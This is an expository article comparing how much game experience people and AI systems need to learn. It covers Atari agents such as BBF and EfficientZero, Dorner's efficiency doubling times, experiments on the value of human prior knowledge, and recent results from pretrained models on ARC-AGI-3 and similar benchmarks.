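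Just after each reset, BBF calculates each training target by adding up the rewards from the next ten steps and using the network's estimate for the rest. This spreads information about rewards quickly, but it includes the results of old, worse decisions. Over the next 10,000 updates, the number of steps falls to three, which is slower but eventually more accurate. The discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over the same period, which extends the agent's planning from roughly 2 seconds ahead to 22.

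BBF also keeps SPR's prediction task and a slowly changing copy of the network for calculating targets. Removing the prediction task made BBF's results substantially worse. EfficientZero is a quite different agent, but it also depended on a very similar task, comparing predicted states with actual ones.

Whether BBF or EfficientZero did better depends on the statistic. BBF had the higher mean, at 225%, and a slightly higher interquartile mean, at 105% to EfficientZero's 102%. But its median was 92%, and it beat the tester on only 12 games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* also reports each agent's average shortfall from the tester's score, counting any score above 100% as no shortfall. This was 34% for BBF and 37% for EfficientZero. It is probably the best single measure of whether an agent has reached human level across the games, and by this measure neither agent had reached it.

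BBF took much less computing power to train. A run took 10 hours on half of one graphics processor, while EfficientZero took 8.5 hours on four graphics processors and about 512 CPU cores.

Researchers had tuned methods on the same 26 games for years before BBF, so it might have succeeded partly because its design suited those games. To check, its developers tested it on 29 other Atari games. They also made the console repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, which stops an agent from memorising exact sequences. The new games were considerably harder, but BBF still roughly matched a DQN agent with 500 times as much experience, as it did on the original 26. Its main design choices generally helped even more on the new games. These results are good evidence that BBF's methods are not specific to the original 26 games.

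The two-hour count still leaves out a lot of experience used in tuning. BBF's reported scores come from 50 runs on each of 26 games, or about 2,400 hours of play, and its designers ran many more experiments to choose its settings. The human tester had no such help with these particular games, although people bring other knowledge to them.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean score of 243% and a median of 129%, the highest of the two-hour results discussed here. Its agent samples some of the possible actions, simulates each a few times and then concentrates on the most promising. It needs fewer simulations than EfficientZero. For older experience, it replaces recorded rewards entirely with values from a new search, except early in training, when its model is still unreliable.

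The scores that Wang and colleagues list for individual games give a mean of 268% and a median of 123%, slightly different from the mean and median they published. Both sets of figures put the agent above the human reference, and it beat the tester on 15 games. But it scored zero on Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Random movement almost never gets the chicken across, so the agent never learned that crossing earns a point.

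*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art in July 2025. Many newer agents learn a world model but don't search ahead in it, and their developers usually compare them with others of the same kind. TWISTER, the agent in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), set a record for that group with a mean of 162%. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a similar result. *Simulus* (2025) reports a median of 98% and an interquartile mean of 99%, both close to the human reference. But recent methods can still fall well short of the human tester on individual games. The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) averaged 17 points in Breakout, compared with the tester's 30.5, and 1,320 in Asterix, compared with 8,503.

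| Agent | Year | Play per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 38.6 days | 220% | 96% |
| SimPLe | 2019 | 2 hours | 44% | 14% |
| SPR | 2020 | 2 hours | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2023 | 2 hours | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2 hours | 243% | 129% |
| TWISTER | 2025 | 2 hours | 162% | 77% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 2 hours | 157% | 71% |

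Feigenbaum and colleagues improved BBF by training five copies of its network and averaging their estimates to reduce random errors. Each copy has its own store of experience and draws different batches from it, so the copies don't all make the same mistakes. The interquartile mean rose from 84% to 96%, with both agents making two updates per decision to save computation. A single network of about the same total size scored 72%.

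This improvement took about eight times as much computing as BBF, and the new agent beat BBF on only 15 of the 26 games. Its score is also below the 105% that BBF achieved with eight updates per decision. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect more updates to help their agent too, but they haven't tested this.

### Dorner's doubling times

Dorner measured how quickly sample efficiency had improved up to 2020. For each algorithm, he found how many samples it needed to reach a fixed score. Sample efficiency is the inverse of that number, so an algorithm that needs half as many samples is twice as efficient. This avoids having to decide whether twice the score means twice the skill.

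He searched for papers on each task and read the sample counts off their published learning curves rather than training agents himself. For each paper's publication date, he recorded the lowest count achieved so far, even if that paper had not improved on it. He then fitted an exponential trend to these values. Including papers that set no record lets periods without progress affect the trend and reduces the influence of any single unusual result.

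For Atari, he used the median human-normalised score over 57 games and four older algorithms as targets.

| Target | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|
| DQN | 11 months |
| Double DQN | 10 months |
| Dueling DQN | 15 months |
| C51 | 18 months |

Dorner also looked at simulated robots. In state-based control, where the program receives exact information such as the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, efficiency doubled every 5 to 24 months, with an average of 11. In pixel-based control, where the program has to learn from images, it doubled every 4 to 9 months, with an average of 5. The pixel-based estimates are less reliable because the benchmark had existed only since 2018. Dorner points out that if one of these trends continued, a simulated walker would reach a fixed score from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

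Almost all the improvements came from algorithms that can reuse old experience. Some explored better or corrected a tendency to overestimate values. In pixel-based control, many also learned to summarise images through an extra task, much as SPR and EfficientZero do.

The largest projects used far more samples even as algorithms came to need fewer. The biggest Atari run in Dorner's data used 90 billion frames per game, 450 times as many as DQN and equal to 47.6 years of play. (His paper converts DQN's 200 million frames to 38.6 hours, but at 60 frames a second they last 38.6 days.) Total sample use doubled about every seven months. The best median score doubled every 12 months without a limit on frames and every 23 months with a limit of 200 million. Dorner concludes that about half of the progress in scores came from using more samples.

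His doubling times are rough. Published curves often stop short of the best score the same paper reports, especially for DQN, so progress since DQN may look faster than it was. He also couldn't retune old algorithms to learn from less data. Rainbow's tenfold improvement suggests that some of them could have done much better. If so, part of the trend reflects a change in what researchers were trying to achieve. Progress was also uneven, as the most sample-efficient result he found for all 57 games was from 2018 and had not been beaten by 2020.

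### Checking the trend against later results

Cutting play from 38.6 days to two hours requires sample efficiency to rise by a factor of about 463, or 8.9 doublings. At Dorner's Atari rates of 10 to 18 months per doubling, counting from DQN's publication in February 2015, an agent would match DQN after two hours of play sometime between mid-2022 and mid-2028. DQN's median score was close to human level, so this is also a rough forecast for reaching human-level scores after two hours of play.

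EfficientZero reached human scores with two hours of play in late 2021, slightly before the earliest of these dates. That implies sample efficiency doubled about every nine months. EfficientZero's median score was higher than DQN's, but its mean was lower. This comparison uses the 26 easier games, whereas Dorner fitted his trend to 57.

BBF provides a better test because its developers also compared it with DQN on 55 games. In one comparison, BBF with two hours of play roughly matched a DQN agent with 500 times as much experience. This implies that sample efficiency doubled every 11 months from February 2015 to May 2023, the same as Dorner's estimate for the DQN target. In another, two hours of BBF matched 256 hours of DQN, which implies a doubling every 14 months. The results probably differ because DQN improved little late in its training. Either way, Dorner's Atari trend held up well for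 about three years after his data ended.

It's harder to tell whether the trend has continued since then, because researchers usually report only the score after two hours. If efficiency had kept doubling every 11 months after EfficientZero, an agent in late 2026 would need only about two and a half minutes of play to reach the same level, or about 11 minutes if it had doubled every 18 months. An agent that learned this quickly would probably score far above the human reference after two hours. But the best median in the table rose only from 109% in 2021 to 129% in 2024, and none of the later agents in it did better, so progress on this test has probably slowed.

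## What prior knowledge is worth

The tester whose scores define human level on Atari practised each game for about two hours, but already knew about objects, gravity, doors and keys from a lifetime of experience. EfficientZero started each game with random network weights. Counting samples only from the start of practice therefore mixes differences in how well the two learn with differences in how much they already knew.

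On paper, the two are easy to separate. Let N_P(K) be the number of samples a person needs to reach some level when starting from knowledge K, and N_M(K) the number a machine needs. K_P is what the person really knows beforehand, and K_M is what the machine knows. The measured gap is then

N_M(K_M) / N_P(K_P) = [N_M(K_M) / N_P(K_M)] × [N_P(K_M) / N_P(K_P)].

The last factor is how much slower the person would learn with only the machine's prior knowledge. The factor before it measures learning ability, because it compares the two learners from the same starting point. If a program with no prior knowledge needs 1,000 times as many samples as a person, and the person would need 50 times as many without prior knowledge, the remaining factor of 20 is the difference in learning ability.

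Another way to measure what prior knowledge is worth is to give the machine the person's knowledge. The two methods may give different answers, since the same knowledge may help one learner more than another. Nobody can carry out either method completely, but researchers have made a serious attempt at each.

### A platform game with the clues removed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, redrew a game so that players could use less of what they already knew. The player climbs platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, collects a key and takes it to a door. Most versions changed only the game's appearance and kept the layout and shortest route. Each version had 120 players recruited online, and nobody played twice. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

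| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects drawn with misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same, but every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
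| All of the visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

("The same" in the sixth row refers to the textured version, not to the misleading pictures.)

Plain blocks hide what an object means. Nearly everyone in the original game went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when both were blocks. The textured background hides affordances, or what a thing can be used for, such as standing or climbing. Decoys hurt performance more than either change, because people normally visit anything that stands out, and now everything does. Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys hurt performance much less, and players took about three minutes on average in each case.

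In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many participants said they could solve the game only by memorising it. The game had a 30-minute limit, so the 20-minute average probably understates how slow people were.

The new pictures might simply have been harder to look at. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game, since the full game was too hard for it. The agent earned a bonus for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. Hiding meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to its performance. It took nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network detects the same patterns everywhere in an image. The designers had built in that piece of prior knowledge.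 This check is useful but incomplete, since a cluttered screen could confuse people without affecting a network.

Prior knowledge appears to explain part of the gap. In an early version of the small game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs and the agent about 4 million, a ratio of roughly 1,300. When the clues to meaning and use were removed, people needed 6,500 and the agent still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell to about 600. If hiding everything slowed people 11-fold here, as it did in the larger game, the ratio would be about 120.

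That remainder is a rough upper estimate of the difference in learning ability. Even in the hardest version, people knew that things fall, that the left arrow means left and that games have goals. The agent's method also dates from 2017, and later agents need much less play, as the Atari results show. So prior knowledge was worth at least a factor of ten in this game, and we can't tell from the experiment how much more.

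Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. They all went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program that starts with human assumptions

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent with human assumptions built in. EMPA assumes from the start that a game consists of objects of different kinds, that objects affect each other when they touch, and that the game ends when some kind of object runs out. It has to discover everything else.

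EMPA represents its beliefs about a game as a short program. One part describes how each kind of object moves, another what happens when two kinds collide, and a third how the player wins or loses. A program might specify, for example, that yellow objects chase the player, that touching one is fatal, and that the player wins once no blue objects remain. EMPA scores each candidate program θ by Bayes' rule,

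p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) · p(θ),

where s is everything that has happened on the screen and a is the list of actions taken. All programs start out equally likely, so the score depends on how well a program predicts what happened.

With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible programs. Identifying the right one takes only about 125 bits of information, so in principle 125 well-chosen yes-or-no observations could be enough. EMPA needs few collisions because it assumes that the same two kinds always interact in the same way. Ten kinds make 45 pairs, and one collision usually reveals a pair's rule. If a later collision breaks the rule, EMPA looks for a condition that explains the exception, such as a door that opens only for a player who holds a key.

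EMPA therefore explores by planning to bring about contacts it hasn't yet seen, and it tests the player's contacts again after picking something up. To plan, it runs its best program forward and searches through the imagined results, at first up to 1,000. It gives credit for winning, for partial progress (one fewer diamond to collect) and for getting closer to the next useful object. It drops any imagined state that contains nothing new. EMPA plans again when the game departs from its prediction in a way that matters.

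Tsividis and colleagues tested it on 90 games. They took 17 games from an existing competition, wrote ten more in the same style, and altered the rules of these 27 to produce the rest. For comparison, 300 people played six games each, giving 20 players per game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, with the colours shuffled between players, so people lacked the clues to meaning that Dubey and colleagues had found so useful.

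The measure of learning efficiency was

κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken).

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who wins two of the five in a million steps scores 0.0000008, about 6,000 times less.

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people on roughly two thirds. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of those. Rainbow did no better on average.

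The comparison puts double DQN and Rainbow at a greater disadvantage than necessary. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions. At that point, double DQN was still choosing most of its moves at random, and Rainbow was set to store 20,000 steps before it started learning. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that neither program was designed to learn this fast, and don't offer either as an account of human learning.

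EMPA also had a great deal of help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it was told which object it controlled and which were walls. Most importantly, its programs used part of the language the games were written in, so its candidates always included the right program or one close to it. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well when the language matches the games less closely.

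EMPA failed badly on many games when random moves replaced its planned exploration, even though it could still describe the rules. Knowing what to explore seems to matter about as much as having a language to describe the rules.

One commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes EMPA as evidence that much of people's speed comes from what they already know, because a known learning method matched them once it had similar knowledge. Another objects that EMPA isn't a deep learning system and so isn't evidence about deep learning. EMPA does make it less likely that human speed on such games depends on some undiscovered learning rule. But we can't conclude from it that a neural network with the same knowledge would do as well, and nobody has found a way to put exactly that knowledge into one.

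### Ten lives and a piece of advice

People also start with knowledge that others pass on to them. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) measured the value of such knowledge using ten games of the same type, each with four levels. Each of the 120 participants played five of the games. A third learned only by playing, while the others also read advice from an earlier human or machine player.

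Without advice, the median participants solved nine of the ten games within ten lives. The researchers' own model, a descendant of EMPA that keeps 20 candidate programs at a time, solved all ten. Double DQN didn't solve any levels, as expected, because it has hardly begun to learn after ten lives. An agent built on LLaMA-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024, solved at most one level of each game and often none. Language models change quickly, so this result is already old. The section on unfamiliar games covers what pretrained models did in 2026.

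A version of the planner that was given the true rules solved most games in its first life, so in these games, learning the rules takes almost all of the samples.

With a message from an earlier human player, the median number of attempts fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. The model uses a language model to estimate how likely a person who believed a given set of rules would be to write the message, and favours the rules that make it likely. Advice helped people least in games that depended on quick reactions. About 11% of the messages contained mistakes. One player who read a warning about harmless green blocks avoided them for three whole attempts.

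A player who wins after two attempts with advice has also drawn on someone else's attempts. Whether to count those attempts is a small part of a much larger dispute about prior knowledge.

### Should childhood and evolution count?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most comparisons are unfair because they match a person who has years of experience with perception, movement and language against a network that starts from nothing. It argues that the human count should include childhood, on the grounds that childhood is training.

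For Go, the person still needs far less experience than the system, even when all of their waking life counts as training. Lee Sedol had been awake for about 193,000 hours by the age of 33. If each of those hours had taught him as much as an hour-long game of Go, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would still be 25 times as much experience. For Atari, counting waking life reverses the result. DQN would need about 53,000 hours to learn all 57 standard games at 926 hours each, while a 30-year-old has been awake for about 175,000. But those hours also prepared the person for cooking, conversation and everything else, so counting them all as Atari training is hardly fair either.

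It is also unclear how to measure what a person learns in childhood. The post estimates that about 300 terabytes of information reach a child's brain from the eyes by age 12, more than the text used to train a leading language model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in a comment on the post that people born blind are just as intelligent. If losing most of the data has so little effect on intelligence, its volume is a poor measure of what the child learned from it.

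Evolution is the larger source of prior knowledge. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. He describes evolution as a slow outer loop of learning and an individual's learning as a fast inner loop. The outer loop has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals. Training a network from random initial weights has to replace both loops, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

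The main objection is that very little of this can pass through the genome. By Zador's own figures, a full wiring diagram of the brain would need about 600,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or less than a gigabyte. Naming the target of each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections takes 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in total. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) concludes that evolution can't have supplied anything like the trained parameters of a large model, which take up terabytes. He thinks that evolution more probably supplied good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning happens within a lifetime.

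Zador accepts the arithmetic but concludes that a genome can hold rules for wiring a brain, because a short rule can specify a very large network. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested this idea on a network that reads handwritten digits. They trained a second network, 322 times smaller, to generate the connections of the first. The digit reader it produced was right 94% of the time before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random connections and 98% after full training.

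This is good evidence that a small genome can encode a lot of skill, but not that it makes an animal learn faster. In a harder task with colour photographs, the compressed start put the network further along the usual learning curve, but it then improved at the usual rate. Compressed knowledge of digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes. The 322-fold compression is also far less than 600,000-fold.

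The genome argument therefore rules out inheriting a copy of a trained brain, but not inheriting assumptions, which can be very compact. The code for a program like EMPA would take up a tiny fraction of a gigabyte, and its assumptions about objects and contact were enough for human-level efficiency on most of the 90 games. Dubey and colleagues note that babies seem to have a basic notion of objects by two months, and that players did worst without the clues that correspond to what infants grasp earliest.

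Go and Montezuma's Revenge are far too recent to have shaped human evolution, so any knowledge that evolution contributed must be general. Knowledge of keys, ladders and princesses comes from culture. This reduces how much of a player's prior knowledge should be attributed to evolution, but not to zero, because general assumptions helped more than specific ones in Dubey's experiment.

Patel has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the genome. An educated person can pick up a new programming language from little material, while a pretrained model needs the work of many experts to master a new skill. If the trillions of words used to train a language model merely made up for evolution, the person shouldn't still have this advantage. The post's answer is that a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar notation after a single example, without any change to its parameters. Both claims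 can be true, since picking up a notation for one session takes much less learning than mastering a profession. A pretrained model can therefore look very efficient or very inefficient, depending on which kind of learning the test measures.

### Charging the machine

A comparison that counts people's prior experience has to count machines' prior experience too. Patel estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Much of that data describes doors, keys and gravity, and some of it describes particular games. If such a model completes a game in a hundred moves, that count leaves out the experience it gained in training.

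Designers give a program prior knowledge, much as evolution gives it to people. AlphaGo Zero's developers supplied the rules and the search, Dubey's agent had a network suited to images, and EMPA had a language made for its games. Each of these choices came out of earlier experiments, most of which never appear in a program's total. It would be inconsistent to count the failures of natural selection as part of a person's experience but count only the final run for a program.

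### Comparisons that remain meaningful

No single ratio can settle all this, because people use the comparison to answer different questions.

Two learners have to start with the same knowledge before we can tell which gets more from a sample. Byrnes proposes a demanding version of this test, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours of driving lessons. He argues that no existing algorithm could then drive as well as a person. The post's author replied with a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could do it after about two years of varied driving. That system would use far less total experience than a teenager, but nearly 600 times as much driving if the two years are continuous. The reply may well be right about total experience, but Byrnes asked what an algorithm could learn from 30 hours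 of lessons when it already had a person's background knowledge.

An employer or a games studio usually wants to know how soon a system will be good at something new. The right comparison for that gives each learner, with whatever it already knows, the **same added experience**, measured in games, lives or hours. The two-hour Atari test and the ten-life limit of Colas and colleagues both work this way. Neither can show why one learner did better, but that doesn't matter for this purpose.

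A third measure is the **total resources** needed to produce a skilled player from nothing. It should include pretraining data, failed designs, computing and practice inside a learned model. On practice, Byrnes argues that even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules, its 40 million practice games would still be an important fact about how it learns. The total then has to be divided by the number of tasks and copies it serves. Patel observes that a company can spread one very wasteful training run over billions of sessions, whereas every human expert has to learn from the beginning.

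The program used 4.9 million games of Go and Lee used 50,000, but Lee started with much more knowledge. These counts don't show how much of the hundredfold difference would remain if both had started with the same knowledge, whether as little as the program had or as much as Lee had.

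## Unfamiliar games: people against pretrained models

AlphaGo Zero and EfficientZero started from random weights, so the amount they played was the natural measure of their learning. A language model has already trained on trillions of words before it plays a game. Researchers therefore count the actions it needs in a game it has never seen and compare that count with the number needed by people who are also playing for the first time. The comparison counts only experience in the new game, not the extensive knowledge that the model and the people already have.

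The top score on ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of this kind, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. By then the leading model needed about half as many actions as a typical person who succeeded.

Most of these models learn within their context, the text a model can read when it chooses its next action, while their parameters stay fixed. Each move and its result are added to the context, and the model works out the rules from this record. It therefore loses what it learned if the record is removed. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K3 play a set of new games several times each. Its score rose by 16.9 points between the early and late attempts when it could read the full record of its earlier attempts, and by 0.3 points without the record.

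### ARC-AGI-3 and its human players

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that the foundation's own studio designed. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

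The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys. A player should need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose, which are close to the assumptions built into EMPA. The designers also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

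Twenty-five of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and another 55 for a competition. These 110 are harder than the public games and designed to be unlike them.

The foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game once, with a limit of 30 minutes. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of its ten players completed every level.

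The foundation bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule. The claim means that somebody solved each game, but many individual attempts failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%.

### How the score works

For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If an agent completes the level in a actions, its score for the level is

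S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that matches the baseline scores 100%. One that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A level it doesn't complete scores zero. The cap of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115% as the most an agent can score on a level, but the formula squares the cap too, which makes it 132%.)

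Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15 and the last 5/15. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first four gets at most 10/15, however efficient it was.

Suppose an agent matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many actions on level 4 and never solves level 5. Its score is

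(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47%.

An agent that solved all five levels with 1.46 times the human number of actions would also score 47%. The score combines how often an agent succeeds with how quickly it does so, so it can't be converted into a ratio of experience.

Low scores mostly reflect failure to complete levels. To save money, the foundation stops a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A level completed at that limit scores 4%, so a model with a total score of 0.5% must have left most levels unsolved.

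### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The next table lists the main results by date. The harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
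| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's own features | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider's own features | 100% |

The March figure comes from a revision the foundation made in April. At the launch, Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the testers had time to try Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort, so 30.16% may not be its best possible score.

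The December result comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual competition. It also reports that Tufa Labs won the contest for ARC-AGI-3 programs with 72.56%. The winning entries run offline, without access to a commercial model. But competitors prepare for this type of game in advance, so their scores aren't comparable with those of a general model that plays the games without such preparation.

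Astra's action counts are more informative than its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider's features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline excludes everyone who failed the level, so it is fairly demanding.

The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a level works, it usually finishes about as efficiently as a person. Scores therefore probably rose during 2026 mainly because models understood more levels, and less because they gradually used fewer actions per level. The foundation had expected action counts to keep separating people from machines even after machines could solve the games.

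### What the two harnesses change

The standard harness lets a model read its past moves and any notes it wrote beside them, but deletes the model's hidden reasoning after every action. OpenAI found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again before each move, and in a long game it lost access to its early discoveries.

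The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. On the public games, similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it generated to one-sixth.

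TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7% with maximum reasoning effort. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

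These are good reasons to treat the harness as part of the system being tested, but the headline goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help from OpenAI's settings and reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the model.

The standard harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people because it lets models keep their reasoning from one move to the next, as human players do.

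### Finding the rules of other new games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people with eight Qwen and DeepSeek models on 12 grid games of the kind used to test EMPA. The 32 human players each learned six of the games while in a brain scanner. Every game had nine levels, and players had one minute for each level. The models read a text description of the screen that named objects only by colour, and their past moves and reasoning stayed in the context.

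People solved 75% of the levels they faced. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65%, and the smallest solved 11%. The top models came close to human results on some games, such as Bait and Zelda, but were far behind on others, such as Lemmings. They still did much better than LLaMA-3.1-70B, the 2024 model that solved at most one level per game in the study by Colas and colleagues.

To compare speed, Botos and colleagues counted the steps each player took before first winning a level. They then measured the distance between each model's distribution of counts and the human distribution on a logarithmic scale. The last column below expresses these distances as typical factors by which model and human counts differ, assuming natural logarithms.

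| Learner | Distance from people | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 22 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 25 |

The language models found the rules in about as many steps as people did, while the two reinforcement learning agents needed more than ten times as many. Several conditions favoured the language models. They had no time limit, and their instructions included general hints about grid games and how to discover rules. The count of steps to a first win also leaves out levels that a model never wins, so a model that solves only the easy levels can look fast.

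After first winning a level, people still needed fewer steps for each later win on it, with a median of 32 compared with between 45 and 88 for the language models. Some of the models repeated their first winning route exactly, including detours, even when their own reasoning had identified a shorter one. This was less common in the larger Qwen models and almost never happened in DeepSeek's.

### Improving over repeated attempts

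Learn2Play Bench tests whether a model keeps getting better at a game. Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, working hard does nothing for the player's career, but stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. The player knows the goal and the available actions. Each game is played five times, except the five hardest, which are played ten times. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game.

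The table shows the best score in a series of attempts, the average over all attempts and the average gain per attempt. OpenCode and Claude Code are harnesses that let a model keep files and run programs.

| Player | Best | Average | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
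| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the top human players outperform the best agents, which is true of peak scores. However, the student in the first row is a different person in each game, picked afterwards for having the highest peak among more than 20 people, while the agents' figures are averages over three runs. Choosing a player for one very good attempt also tends to select someone who improved steeply. Even the five best students have a lower average peak than Opus 5.5, so a typical student probably did considerably worse than the leading agents.

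The records of play are better evidence that people and agents learn differently. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the leading students varied their actions more from one attempt to the next than the agents did. After a disappointing attempt, the students set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. Agents often settled for a strategy that partly worked. One run of Opus 5 failed several times to make a more valuable gem, concluded that such gems were impossible, and kept repeating its existing recipes.

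Some agents also remembered what had worked without understanding why. In half of the games, the characters or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. In a test of these games over ten attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed and 2.2 when the characters or layout did. Opus 5's gain fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5, and Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly better with the changes.

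### Learning by changing the weights

Systems that learn by adjusting their weights during play still need far more experience than people. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had 20 people play eight simple video games for 100 seconds each, with instructions only on the controls. They then trained two standard reinforcement learning methods from scratch on the same games. On six of the eight, at least one method reached the average human score. Reaching that score took one million steps on Flappy Bird and 81 million on CoinRun.

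If the games ran at 60 steps per second, 100 seconds of play was 6,000 steps, so the programs needed about 170 times as much play as people on Flappy Bird and 13,500 times as much on CoinRun. Several of the games are copies of well-known ones, which some participants had probably played before. The 81 million steps for CoinRun would still take only about four minutes at the average training speed Truong and colleagues report for that method.

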